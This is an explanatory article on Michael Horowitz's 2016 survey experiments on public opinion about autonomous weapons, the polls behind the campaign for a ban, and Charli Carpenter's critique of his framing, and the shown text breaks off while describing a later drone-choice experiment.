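# Horowitz's survey experiments on public opposition to killer robots

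## The campaign for a ban and the polls it relied on

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Campaigners call it a "killer robot". Since 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations has pressed for a treaty against such weapons, arguing in part that the public opposes them. The political scientist Michael C. Horowitz tested that claim in survey experiments published in *Research & Politics* in 2016, and found that opposition depends on context, such as whether the weapons protect troops. His findings mattered because poll results could bear on the law of war.

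### The weapons and the campaign

An armed drone has a remote pilot who picks the target and decides when to fire, whereas an autonomous weapon does both with sensors and software once a human has switched it on. Campaigners in 2013 were trying to prevent a technology they expected, so respondents to the early polls were judging something that few of them could have seen in the news. By 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, described the weapons as already in use and spreading.

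The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, began in April 2013. Human Rights Watch co-founded it and coordinated it for years. The campaign originally demanded a preemptive ban on developing, producing and using the weapons. Governments have discussed the matter since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one state can block the rest. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from an existing draft.

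Campaigners did not get the negotiation they wanted. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account from a group that advocates a treaty, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate".

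### From public conscience to a ban

The legal argument rests on the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. Under the modern version, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people caught up in war who are not covered by a treaty are still protected by international law derived from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

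Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic applied the clause to autonomous weapons in *Heed the Call* (2018). The part of their argument that concerns public opinion goes like this:

1. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the clause applies to them.
2. The clause gives weight to the public conscience.
3. The public conscience is against the weapons, on the evidence of polls, experts' open letters and governments' statements.
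4. So the weapons are unlawful or, at the least, states should ban them.

Some lawyers object to applying the Martens Clause to killer robots because they think the general rules of war already cover these weapons well enough. The deeper dispute is over how much weight the clause gives to public conscience. In a 1990s case about nuclear weapons at the International Court of Justice, Britain argued that the clause does not make a weapon illegal by itself, and that anyone who thinks a weapon is illegal has to point to a rule of customary law. If that is right, an opinion poll has no legal force. Human Rights Watch objects that this reading gives the words "public conscience" no effect. Other lawyers treat the clause as a source of law in its own right, so that a weapon the public conscience condemns is unlawful for that reason alone. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, holding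 that where an existing rule is in doubt, courts and states should read it in the way that fits humanity and public conscience.

The more modest conclusion, that states *should* ban the weapons, does not depend on settling the dispute. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army routinely used them in war, and supporters of that ban appealed to the Martens Clause without first agreeing on what it meant. The polls probably matter most politically, because a government may act on the knowledge that six in ten people oppose a weapon, whether or not a court would.

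In a 2017 post on an ICRC blog, the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubted that polls measure the public conscience. He argued that the relevant public is the whole world's, which nobody can reliably sample. Answers also change with the wording of the question, most people know little about the weapons, and opinion can shift quickly. Sparrow would reserve the term "the public conscience" for what emerges from open and inclusive debate, rather than a sum of individual opinions. Human Rights Watch concedes part of this, since it rates the considered statements of experts as better evidence of conscience than surveys.

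Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, defended the use of surveys in a 2014 article for Good Authority. She had just presented survey data at a side event to the Geneva talks, where opponents of a ban called public opinion fickle, easily manipulated and driven by hype. She replied that if the public conscience counts, someone should measure it, and that researchers can check whether people's reasons are moral ones by asking for them.

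### Carpenter's survey of 2013

The polling firm YouGov put Carpenter's questions to 1,000 American adults on 10–12 May 2013, weeks after the campaign's launch. Carpenter (2013) published the wording in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*. For the main question, respondents were first told that human controllers pilot drones, but that several nations were developing robotic weapons able to "independently make targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop". They were then asked how they felt about the trend towards using such completely autonomous weapons in war.

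Of those who answered, 39% were strongly opposed and 16% somewhat opposed, giving the 55% that campaigners later cited. Another 26% were in favour, though only 10% of the whole sample were strongly so, and 18% were not sure. When asked about a campaign for "a global treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life", 53% supported it, 19% opposed it and 28% were unsure.

Carpenter argued in her first report, on the blog Duck of Minerva, that many unsure respondents leaned towards caution. She quoted five of their written comments, which is too few to show how common that view was. Supporters of the weapons most often cited force protection, meaning keeping their own soldiers from harm. Opponents wrote about humanity, conscience and civilians. Almost nobody on either side mentioned that machines might commit fewer war crimes than frightened or angry soldiers.

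The university's press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), puts opposition at 73% among active-duty personnel, 63% among veterans and 62% among military families. Of all active-duty respondents, 65% were strongly opposed. This is striking if force protection is the main attraction, since soldiers might then be expected to be the most supportive. But the evidence is thin, because active-duty troops are such a small part of the population that a sample of 1,000 built to resemble it can include very few of them. A Fox News poll of March 2026 points the other way for a larger group, voters who had served, 54% of whom were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons, a smaller share than among voters as a whole.

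Carpenter also ran a small test inside the survey. Critics had accused the campaign of scaring people with the phrase "killer robots", so YouGov split the sample at random. In the question about the treaty, 500 people read about "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and the other 500 read about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons". The main question was similarly split between "lethal robots" and "robotic weapons". She reported on Duck of Minerva that she found almost no difference between the groups, and none outside the margin of error. This rules out a large effect of the label but not a modest one, because her margin of 3.6 points for the full sample implies that a gap of less than about seven points between the halves could be chance.

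This kind of test is a survey experiment. Respondents are randomly assigned to read different versions of a question, called conditions, so the researcher can attribute a difference in the answers to the wording. Suppose one group reads only the plain question, and a second group first reads a sentence explaining that the weapons would keep American soldiers out of danger. The added sentence is a frame because it stresses one consideration, and the first group's answers are the baseline. If 55% oppose the weapons at baseline and 40% oppose them under the frame (invented numbers), the frame lowered opposition by 15 points. Carpenter varied what the weapons were called but not what respondents knew about their uses.

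### The Ipsos polls

The campaign's best-known numbers come from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed people in many countries at once about the weapons. The campaign commissioned the 2018 and 2020 polls. Ipsos' release on the 2017 poll, *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, does not identify a client, though campaigners have used its results as the starting point of the series.

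| Poll | Countries | Opposed | In support | Not sure | India | Israel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% | 60% in support | not included |
| Late 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% | 50% in support, 37% opposed | 41% in support, 41% opposed |
| Late 2020 | 28 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 56% in support | 53% opposed |

The headline figures for all three polls come from Human Rights Watch. Ipsos's own *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gives an average of 61% for 2020, so the apparent rise from 2018 to 2020 may not be real.

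Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could choose and attack targets without human intervention. The question contrasted these weapons with drones, and respondents said how they felt about their use in war. The wording was nearly neutral, but the mention of a UN review of the weapons' morality may have led some respondents to suspect a problem with them.

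After the 2018 poll, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, said that public sentiment was "hardening". That poll added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, but they do not explain the rise in opposition, because their average was about 61%, the same as the total. The rise came from countries that Ipsos polled both times. In under two years, opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. Human Rights Watch notes that Ipsos slightly revised the question between the two polls, although Ipsos later described the wording as the same in all three polls. Even if the wording did change, swings of that size look more like loosely held opinion than a strengthening moral conviction. The 2020 poll, which added Norway and Switzerland, found almost no further change.

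India was the main exception throughout. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), opposition there was 24 points below the average and support was more than double the average. Israel was evenly split in that poll, but by 2020 a majority of Israelis were opposed, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*. The samples in both countries had only about 500 people, who were more urban and better off than the population, so India's 50% or 60% support describes connected Indians. The 61% for 2018 is also hard to read as world opinion, because it is an unweighted average of the 26 national figures and counts Hungary as heavily as India. Ipsos warns in the notes to a later 27-country poll (2024), conducted for the advocacy group Lex International, that its country average does not account for population.

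Opponents' reasons were again mostly moral. In 2018, 66% of them said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% said that the weapons would be unaccountable (respondents could choose several reasons). But 45% worried about technical failure, a concern that more reliable machines might ease.

### American polls in 2026

The subject returned to the American news in early 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Two policy organisations released polls within a fortnight, both conducted by Morning Consult.

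The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, commissioned a survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% wanted a human always to make the final decision before lethal force is used. Only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. The largest group, 49%, supported researching them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even research. The low opposition to research is a problem for a campaign that set out to stop development as well as use. The results also show why it was a mistake for the press releases on Carpenter's survey and the 2018 Ipsos poll to report opposition to *developing* the weapons, when the questions were about using them.

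Polls without an advocacy sponsor also lean toward opposition. In the Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters, nearly two-thirds were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons, and 93% wanted a human to make the final decision on a strike that could kill. The parties had diverged since 2013, when Carpenter found opposition across the political spectrum. In the Fox survey, 52% of Republicans were comfortable, compared with 27% of Democrats. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it, but that question includes systems in which a person still approves each shot, so it is not specifically about autonomous weapons.

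Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, released the other Morning Consult poll, of 2,200 adults on 6–8 March. Its press release, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), led with the 75% who agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment". The full results, published in *National Tracking Poll* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), show that 57% of the same respondents said no and 29% said yes when asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a life in war. The word "ever" probably accounts for some of the difference between the two results. Someone who would accept an autonomous weapon in one narrow case, such as defending a base under attack, has to answer yes to that question but can still agree that decisions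 to kill should involve human judgment.

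## What Horowitz tested and found

A single general poll question cannot distinguish people who reject autonomous weapons in every case from people who would accept them in some. Horowitz's 2016 experiment tested whether opposition holds once people have reasons to want the weapons. This account is based on Carpenter's critique, Horowitz's published reply to her and later papers, not on the original article.

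Horowitz, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, accepts that Carpenter's 2013 survey showed widespread opposition in principle, but doubts that it shows how people would react in a real debate. Most Americans know little about foreign policy and had hardly thought about autonomous weapons, so some of their answers may be what the political scientist John Zaller calls non-attitudes, roughly opinions people form because a pollster asks for them. In a real debate, people would first hear arguments from officials and campaigners, and Horowitz used his frames to represent those arguments.

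According to the CNAS notice *Presentation on Public Opinion and Security Issues of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), Horowitz, then an adjunct fellow at the think tank, spoke to diplomats about public opinion at the UN talks in April 2015. Carpenter had taken her survey to Geneva a year earlier.

### The nuclear study he built on

Carpenter's critique on Duck of Minerva traces Horowitz's design to a survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion*, where Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested how strongly Americans object to using nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald had argued that a taboo explains why no country has used one since 1945. Erik Voeten of Georgetown University set out the logic of the test in Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011): if people consider something taboo, changing its advantages and drawbacks should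 not easily change their view that it is wrong. So the researchers varied the military benefit of a nuclear strike and measured whether support rose with it.

The numbers come from an interview with Press in Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*. YouGov assembled five groups of about 150 people, each meant to represent the American public. In the main scenario, they read an invented news story in which terrorists in Syria had acquired stolen Russian nuclear weapons and the United States could attack their base with conventional or nuclear weapons. The three basic versions all gave the nuclear strike a 90% chance of success and differed only in the conventional strike's chance. Respondents said which strike they preferred, and whether they would approve of a nuclear strike if they heard about it afterwards. In a further version, the nuclear strike was twice as likely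 to work but would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians, while the conventional strike would kill 100.

| Conventional strike's chance of success | Preferred the nuclear strike | Would approve of it afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, the same as the nuclear strike | about 20% | nearly 48% |
| 70% | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| 45% | 68.6% | 77.2% |
| Half that of the nuclear strike, which would kill 25,000 civilians | 39% | 52% |

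The 20% is calculated from Press's ratio of "roughly 4 to 1" in favour of the conventional strike. Press and his colleagues had expected a strong aversion and planned to measure how large a military advantage would overcome it. "We found you barely have to put a finger on the scale," he said.

Groups of 150 give a margin of error of about eight points, so 51.4% does not establish that a majority preferred the nuclear strike. The rise in approval from 48% to 56% could also be chance. But the jump in preference from 20% to 51% is far too big to be chance, and so is the drop in the last row, where the prospect of 25,000 dead civilians cut the preference for a nuclear strike by about 30 points. (A commenter on Carpenter's critique corrected its claim that the researchers did not measure the effect of civilian deaths.) People were weighing harms as well as benefits, as one would expect them to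 do with an ordinary weapon rather than a forbidden one.

The reasons people gave fit this reading. Press and colleagues report that opponents of nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. According to the Strauss Center's *Atomic Attitudes* (2011), a summary of a talk by Valentino, respondents expressed fewer ethical concerns as the weapons became more useful. This complicates attempts to measure moral conviction separately from military advantage.

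Opponents of autonomous weapons had mostly given moral reasons to both Carpenter and Ipsos. They might therefore have been harder to persuade than opponents of a nuclear strike, so it was worth trying the same kind of test on them.

A 2025 study by Sagan and Valentino, described in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, revealed a limitation of such tests. When people read arguments about nuclear use together with counter-arguments, most messages had little lasting effect. The exception was the warning about precedent, which continued to lower support even after people had read the replies to it. An argument may therefore sway people more when they read it on its own than when they hear it in a debate where someone answers it. This limitation also applies to Horowitz's experiments, because respondents read the case for the weapons without a reply.

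### The design of the 2016 experiment

Horowitz's baseline group answered a version of Carpenter's question without added context. Other respondents first read framing text, which Horowitz says focused on issues such as protecting US troops and military effectiveness. Some read that autonomous weapons were more effective than other weapons, and others read that they were not.

The two effectiveness versions are useful as a pair because, if two groups read the same scenario and only the weapon's effectiveness differs, a gap between their answers must come from effectiveness or chance. Comparing a framed group with the baseline also picks up the effects of the scenario itself. Any scenario gives respondents more to think about than a bare question does, and one in which American soldiers are in danger may raise support for any weapon.

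Horowitz also tested whether how much people knew about autonomous weapons affected their opinions, though he gives no result for this in his reply. He asked about their attitude to robots in general too, which helps separate people who dislike all robots from people who object to armed ones. *Algorithmic Aversion*, a later experiment on the same subject, reused his question.

No group read that the weapons were definitely worse than the alternatives. Horowitz explains that Carpenter had already found opposition at the baseline, and he strongly suspected that negative information about the weapons would only increase it. Favourable descriptions were a harder test of that opposition. He argues that if nobody had changed their mind even when told that the weapons were better and would keep troops safer, that would have been "especially strong evidence" of how firm opposition was.

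This is a sound reason for the choice, but it means that the two possible outcomes were not equally informative. Frames change answers on most subjects that people know little about, so nearly everyone would have predicted some movement, and a complete lack of it would have been remarkable. Finding some movement rules out the idea that Americans reject the weapons whatever the circumstances, but few people held that idea, and the result does not show how deep the opposition goes. Carpenter made a separate charge in her critique, that the choice of frames also made the study one-sided.

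### The baseline and the shift

At the baseline, 48% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, according to Carpenter's critique on Duck of Minerva (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Carpenter and Horowitz both treat this as a replication of her survey, though Horowitz qualifies it with "in part". He argues that getting a result similar to hers from a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach) should increase confidence in the experiment.

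Opponents outnumbered supporters in both surveys, but by 29 points in Carpenter's and only 10 in Horowitz's, where they made up 48% of respondents. Horowitz's recruitment method, the question wording, or a real change in opinion after 2013 could explain the difference. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of opposition among Americans as a whole in 2016.

A convenience sample is less of a problem for the comparison between groups. If the sample contained too many technology enthusiasts, random assignment would have spread them about evenly over the baseline and framed groups, so they would have raised support in every group and left the gap between groups roughly the same. But enthusiasts might respond more strongly than other people to being told that a weapon works well, which would make the measured gap larger than the gap in the country as a whole.

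Support rose and opposition fell under the favourable frames. Horowitz says that support increases when the weapons seem more necessary, "defined in several different ways". How much it increased is less clear. Horowitz writes of "significantly" more support, but in statistics that word usually means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, whatever its size. *Algorithmic Aversion* reports that opposition weakens "substantially" when the weapons offer greater military utility than the alternatives, while Carpenter calls respondents who were given the frames "somewhat" less averse.

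She does give one number, that 50% remained strongly opposed after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. This is hard to accept, because only 48% of the baseline group were opposed at all. The favourable frame would have to have increased opposition, and both she and Horowitz say the opposite. She also does not name the condition behind the figure, so it is not a sound basis for estimating the size of the effect.

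### What follows from the data

Horowitz's main conclusion is that "public opposition to autonomous weapons is contextual". The experiment shows this, at least for these frames and respondents, because randomly chosen groups read different contexts and gave different answers. Carpenter does not dispute it. But Horowitz also says, in a sentence she quotes, that opposition is contextual "rather than being widespread", and the data do not support that contrast. An opinion can be common and still depend on circumstances, and more of his baseline respondents opposed the weapons than supported them.

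Horowitz also concluded that it is too early to claim, on the basis of public opposition, that the weapons violate the public conscience, the standard in the Martens Clause. He reasoned that if presenting the weapons positively raises support, opinion can still change, so people should be careful about asserting what the public thinks.

The experiment shows that support rises, but not why. Most people think killing is wrong except in self-defence, and nobody takes that exception as a sign that their objection to murder is weak. The respondents who changed sides may similarly have objected to machines that kill except where the machines would save their own soldiers. In that case their moral view was settled all along, and the general question was too broad to reveal it. Or they may have had no view and gone along with the last thing they had read, in which case Horowitz is right that the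 baseline is weak evidence of anyone's moral views. Both explanations predict the same shift in the answers, so the shift isn't evidence for one over the other.

Horowitz concludes only that it is "too early" to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience, which leaves room for later evidence. He wants a high bar for anyone who claims that a weapon violates the global public conscience or that it does not, so a government could not fairly cite answers to his framed questions as proof that the public accepts autonomous weapons. He also asks for more representative surveys outside the United States. These would be necessary even if American opinion were stable, because the clause is not about the conscience of Americans alone.

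Horowitz says his paper takes no side on whether to ban the weapons, but he draws a practical lesson for campaigners. Opposition found in a general poll might not be there when a society decides whether to build or use the weapons, because that decision will involve a particular scenario. People who want a ban therefore have reason to study which arguments move the public, and he suggests testing moral and humanitarian frames, for and against the weapons, alongside military ones.

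### The 2018 lecture

The behaviour of rival countries can also affect opinion. In March 2018 Horowitz lectured at Colgate University on what The Colgate Maroon-News, the student newspaper, called his recent findings. Its article *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports him saying that people's moral qualms "all of a sudden" went away when they heard that US adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology. The article does not identify the experiment behind this remark.

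The newspaper also reports that cost-benefit framing raised support even among people who read that the weapons would be less effective than human forces. That cannot describe the 2016 experiment, because Horowitz says it had no condition in which the weapons were definitely worse. Either he had added such a condition by 2018 or the reporter misunderstood the "not more effective" condition.

The adversary frame probably matters more in practice than the others, because a government that wanted autonomous weapons would almost certainly use it. Horowitz told the students that the United States might be forced to keep up if Russia and China built them. But the claim that qualms "go away" looks too strong. In a 2018 poll cited in *Adopting AI* (2023), 30% supported developing AI for warfare, and support rose to 45% if adversaries were developing similar weapons. That is a large increase, but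 it is still less than half, and the question covered much more than autonomous weapons. Horowitz's later study with Maxey, *Morally Opposed*, found that moral concerns about autonomous weapons persist.

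## The dispute over what the experiment measured

Carpenter published her critique of the experiment on Duck of Minerva in March 2016. Horowitz replied on the same blog a week later, and she answered him in the comments. She accepted that the frames had changed people's opinions but rejected his inference that it was too early to say autonomous weapons violate the public conscience. In her view, his result had nothing to do with conscience and no bearing on her own survey.

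### Leading questions

Carpenter wrote that researchers who ask leading questions can almost always get the answers they want, whatever the respondents believe. YouGov had advised her not to prime people, so she asked a plain question and invited respondents to explain their answers in their own words. She argued that researchers should learn which considerations matter to people from those explanations, rather than write the considerations into the question.

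Horowitz answered that he had set out to learn how political argument moves opinion, so the added sentences were what he was studying. He also denied that a plain question is neutral, because it counts someone who opposes all weapons as an objector to autonomy. Open-ended questions have problems too, since people with unformed views give unstable answers and many people cannot put a moral feeling into words. Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, report that he also argued in his article that people who get no scenario may picture the Terminator.

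Horowitz makes the stronger case in this exchange. Carpenter said in the comments that she had nothing against survey experiments as such. She wanted to know what people think before they hear any arguments, while he wanted to know what they think afterwards. But his point about people who dislike all weapons also applies to his own study. Random assignment puts such people in every group, and a frame about protecting troops does not separate their view of weapons from their view of autonomy. Separating the two would require a comparison with a human-controlled weapon, which he left to future research.

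In later work on attacks against civilians, Carpenter made an argument very close to Horowitz's case for using frames. An earlier survey by Sagan and Valentino had found Americans fairly insensitive to the targeting of civilians. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) reran a key question from that survey with variations and concluded that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. Carpenter wrote in *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019) that cues about the Geneva Conventions had reversed the result on saturation bombing. She argued that real support would be lower than the original experiment suggested, because generals and human rights groups would bring up the conventions.

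Carpenter remained wary of the method. In *Breaking Bad*, she, Montgomery and Nylen tested whether experiments of this kind change respondents' sensitivity to the laws of war, or even their idea of what those laws are. If they do, the experiments may create some of the permissiveness they measure.

### Frames that favoured the weapons

Carpenter also argued that an experiment on context should cover the weapons' drawbacks. She knew from her own survey that people worried about civilian deaths and robots going haywire, and Horowitz had tested neither. She wrote that he "would have been the first to cry foul" if she had primed people with the idea of robots turning on their masters.

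Millar and Moon give the wording of some of Horowitz's questions. The baseline group said whether they approved of the United States developing autonomous weapons. One framed version added that the weapons would protect American personnel on ships and bases from attack more effectively than the other options. In another, the weapons protected people but were no more effective. Two further versions described weapons used to attack, which were more effective than the other options in one version but not in the other. Carpenter's summary, in which respondents had to assume that the weapons would protect troops and work better than the alternatives, fits only the first of these four framed versions.

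In his defence, Horowitz pointed to the groups who read that the weapons were not more effective, but he conceded that no group read that they were worse. This only partly answers the criticism, because describing a weapon as equally effective, with no stated faults, is at best neutral. His defence is also weakened because he used frames to stand in for a real debate but left out the campaigners' arguments. The design can show that opinion changes, but it is a poor guide to where opinion would settle after people heard both sides.

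Sarah Kreps's work on drone polls suggests how much the missing arguments could matter. Polls had found high support for American drone strikes, but pollsters typically asked about strikes on terrorism suspects without raising doubts about who the targets were. In an experiment she describes in Good Authority, Kreps varied what respondents read about whether the strikes complied with the laws of war and were legally authorised. Support fell from about 52% in the control group to between 27% and 29% when the question raised doubts about whether the targets were combatants or about the effect on civilians. Concerns about legal authorisation made no statistically significant difference.

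Carpenter cited Kreps as a warning against polls with assumptions built into them. But Kreps got her result by giving randomly chosen groups different frames, just as Horowitz did. Her study supports Carpenter's objection to the frames Horowitz chose, but weakens Carpenter's objection to framing itself. The drop in support that Kreps found may not be the same size for autonomous weapons, since the drones she asked about had human pilots.

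Carpenter made mistakes about her other example, the nuclear study that inspired Horowitz. She wrote that national survival was at stake in the study's scenario and that the researchers had not bothered to measure the effect of civilian deaths. But according to Washington Monthly, one of the scenarios was retaliation for an al-Qaeda attack on a cruise ship. A reader who largely agreed with her pointed out in the comments on Duck of Minerva that one version of the study gave the nuclear strike a far higher civilian death toll, and that 39% of respondents still preferred it.

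### Protecting troops or accepting autonomy

Millar and Moon, who belonged to a group that ran its own poll on the weapons, have a different worry about the frames, which is that approval of autonomous weapons that protect sailors may only be approval of protecting sailors. They ask readers to imagine a survey question about whether the government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Someone with no idea what a phased cyclotron is could still answer from their view on terrorism.

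They also suspect that such frames affect people's emotions. In one experiment they cite, people who had just watched a bully beat up a teenager wanted harsher punishment for an unrelated act of negligence. The thought of enemies killing American soldiers might similarly make respondents angry and more willing to approve of any weapon. Describing a robot as a protector could also make people sympathize with it. In another experiment, people hesitated longer before crushing a small robot with a mallet if they had first heard a story about it.

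Millar and Moon acknowledge that nobody had shown that these effects distort surveys about weapons. They agree with Carpenter that Horowitz's conditions were biased, but they partly defend telling respondents that the weapons were more effective than all the alternatives, because this is specific information about the weapon and matters morally to anyone who judges actions by their consequences.

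One remedy would be to give some respondents the same story with a remotely piloted weapon in it. Millar and Moon doubt that pairing questions would help, because people might answer both based only on how the weapon is used. This seems too pessimistic. If separate groups read the two versions and support was equal, that would show that people do not much mind whether a human or a machine picks the target when the weapon is defending a base.

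### Conscience and practical advantage

Carpenter's most important objection rested on her view that a conscience keeps people from pursuing their interests without regard for the consequences. Horowitz had offered respondents a practical benefit and recorded how many changed their minds. She argued that this amounted to asking them "to turn their consciences off" while they answered.

Carpenter compared Horowitz's frames to the "ticking time bomb" questions that pollsters ask about torture, in which torturing a suspect would save lives. She wrote that such scenarios sway some people, but that a majority of Americans opposed torture throughout the Bush years even when they heard them. Her source was *U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009*, in which Gronke, Rejali and colleagues collected 32 polls and found that on average 55% opposed torture and 41% favoured it. The paper also includes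 a close parallel to Horowitz's force-protection frame. Among Marines serving in Iraq in 2006, 39% thought torture was justified to gather information, and 44% thought so if it would save a fellow Marine or soldier. The prospect of saving a comrade raised support slightly but left most Marines opposed, which is the pattern Carpenter described.

However, majority opposition to torture did not last. In a June 2009 poll, 52% favoured torture and 47% opposed it, and in another poll that November, 54% were in favour and 41% against. Gronke and colleagues suggest that torture may have become a partisan symbol, and they note that former Vice President Dick Cheney had returned to public life to defend coercive interrogation. If they are right, political argument shifted opinion even on a practice that most Americans had opposed for years. Horowitz would expect opinion on autonomous weapons, which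 few people had thought about, to be easier to change.

Horowitz also questioned Carpenter's idea of conscience, writing that nothing in the Martens Clause limits conscience to normative beliefs. Even if the clause did, he argued, people can reach a moral judgment by weighing costs and benefits, unless one reads into it a Kantian rule against judging actions by their likely consequences.

Carpenter believed she could separate moral reasons from practical ones by reading what people wrote. In 2013 she sorted opponents' comments by theme and described the analysis on Duck of Minerva as a preliminary cut. The following year she reported in Good Authority that the vast majority of opponents gave moral or humanitarian reasons. One wrote that it is sometimes "better to lose ground but save one's soul". She classed supporters' wish to protect "our troops" as national self-interest.

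That classification is open to challenge, because wanting to keep soldiers alive can be as moral a reason as wanting to spare foreign civilians. A government owes something to the soldiers it sends to fight. Carpenter already accepts some consequences as moral reasons, since she calls it a moral argument when supporters say the weapons would protect civilians better than human soldiers do. If saving soldiers counts too, Horowitz's frames appealed to people's consciences as well as their interests, and Carpenter's contrast between principled opponents and self-interested supporters mostly disappears.

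Some evidence still points to an objection to autonomy itself. Millar and Moon describe a 2012 study in which Moon and two colleagues asked the same people about armed drones with remote pilots and then about drones that would choose their own targets. People who supported the piloted drones but rejected the autonomous ones gave practical reasons for their support, such as soldiers' safety, but rejected autonomy on the principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. The fixed order of the questions may have sharpened the contrast, but better weapon performance would not resolve an objection based on principle.

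A survey experiment can look for objections to a weapon itself by holding the consequences equal and varying the weapon. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use* summarises an experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin that did this with several types of weapon. American respondents judged some weapons differently from others even when casualties and effectiveness were the same. They also preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even if those strikes were somewhat less likely to succeed. So people seem both to weigh consequences and to object to particular weapons, but Horowitz's design could detect only how they weigh consequences.

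### Whether the data refute Horowitz

Carpenter's last claim on Duck of Minerva was that Horowitz's own data prove him wrong. Her main evidence was that, by her account, 50% remained strongly opposed after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 48% baseline. One of the groups that read about attack might have been more opposed than the baseline, but then her description of what they had read would be wrong. Horowitz did not address the figure in his reply.

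Carpenter's argument about the baseline itself was stronger, and Horowitz agreed that his baseline result was similar to hers. But she had asked about a trend towards using the weapons in war, while he asked about the United States developing them. People who want their country to have a weapon in reserve could oppose the first and approve of the second, which may explain part of the gap between the 55% opposition she found and his 48%.

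Horowitz's general defence was that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience, only to show that opinion depends on context. This is fair, since an experiment can show that answers vary with context without establishing the public's underlying view. But by the same reasoning, a later poll that found a majority in favour of the weapons would not establish that view either.

### Polls and the public conscience

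Horowitz and Carpenter agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Carpenter wrote that public opinion is malleable and that politicians and pollsters can manipulate it. In the comments, she called polls "only one blunt instrument" for measuring the public conscience and said that measuring it more reliably would require data from around the world.

Horowitz likewise cited the philosopher Peter Asaro for the view that public attitudes are only one part of the public conscience. Human Rights Watch (2018) quotes Asaro's definition of conscience as "feeling compelled by, or believing in, a specific moral obligation or duty". A person can dislike a weapon without feeling such a duty, so counting the people who dislike it does not measure conscience. Asaro would also look to public discussion, scholarship and even art. Human Rights Watch accepts that polls are not enough by themselves,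 because the answers depend on the question, as Horowitz argued, and may not reflect moral thought, as Carpenter argued.

Carpenter held that the public conscience "clearly favors caution" in developing the weapons, while Horowitz denied that anyone could yet say the weapons violate it. These positions are compatible, since a person can want caution about a weapon without thinking it should be illegal. The American surveys reasonably support Carpenter's claim, at least for Americans, but they fall well short of what campaigners would need to make the legal claim that the weapons violate the public conscience.

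## What later experiments and surveys found

Carpenter had complained that Horowitz never tested what people think when civilians are at risk, and Horowitz had left the comparison with a human-controlled weapon to future research. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka examined both in *Algorithmic Aversion* (2023), the first detailed test of how the risk to civilians affects opinion. An earlier study by the three, published in 2022, looked at how a weapon's autonomy affects approval of strikes that kill civilians and blame for the deaths, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments*, an announcement from the Peace Research Center Prague, which Smetana heads.

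### Choosing between two drones

In June 2022 the researchers showed 999 American adults, recruited online, a story about a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force suspects that a training camp is hidden in a village. Its commander can strike with a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot selects the targets, or an autonomous drone, whose software selects them. Respondents read that a strike from afar would keep the UN troops safe but might kill civilians mistaken for insurgents, and then said which drone they wanted the commander to use.

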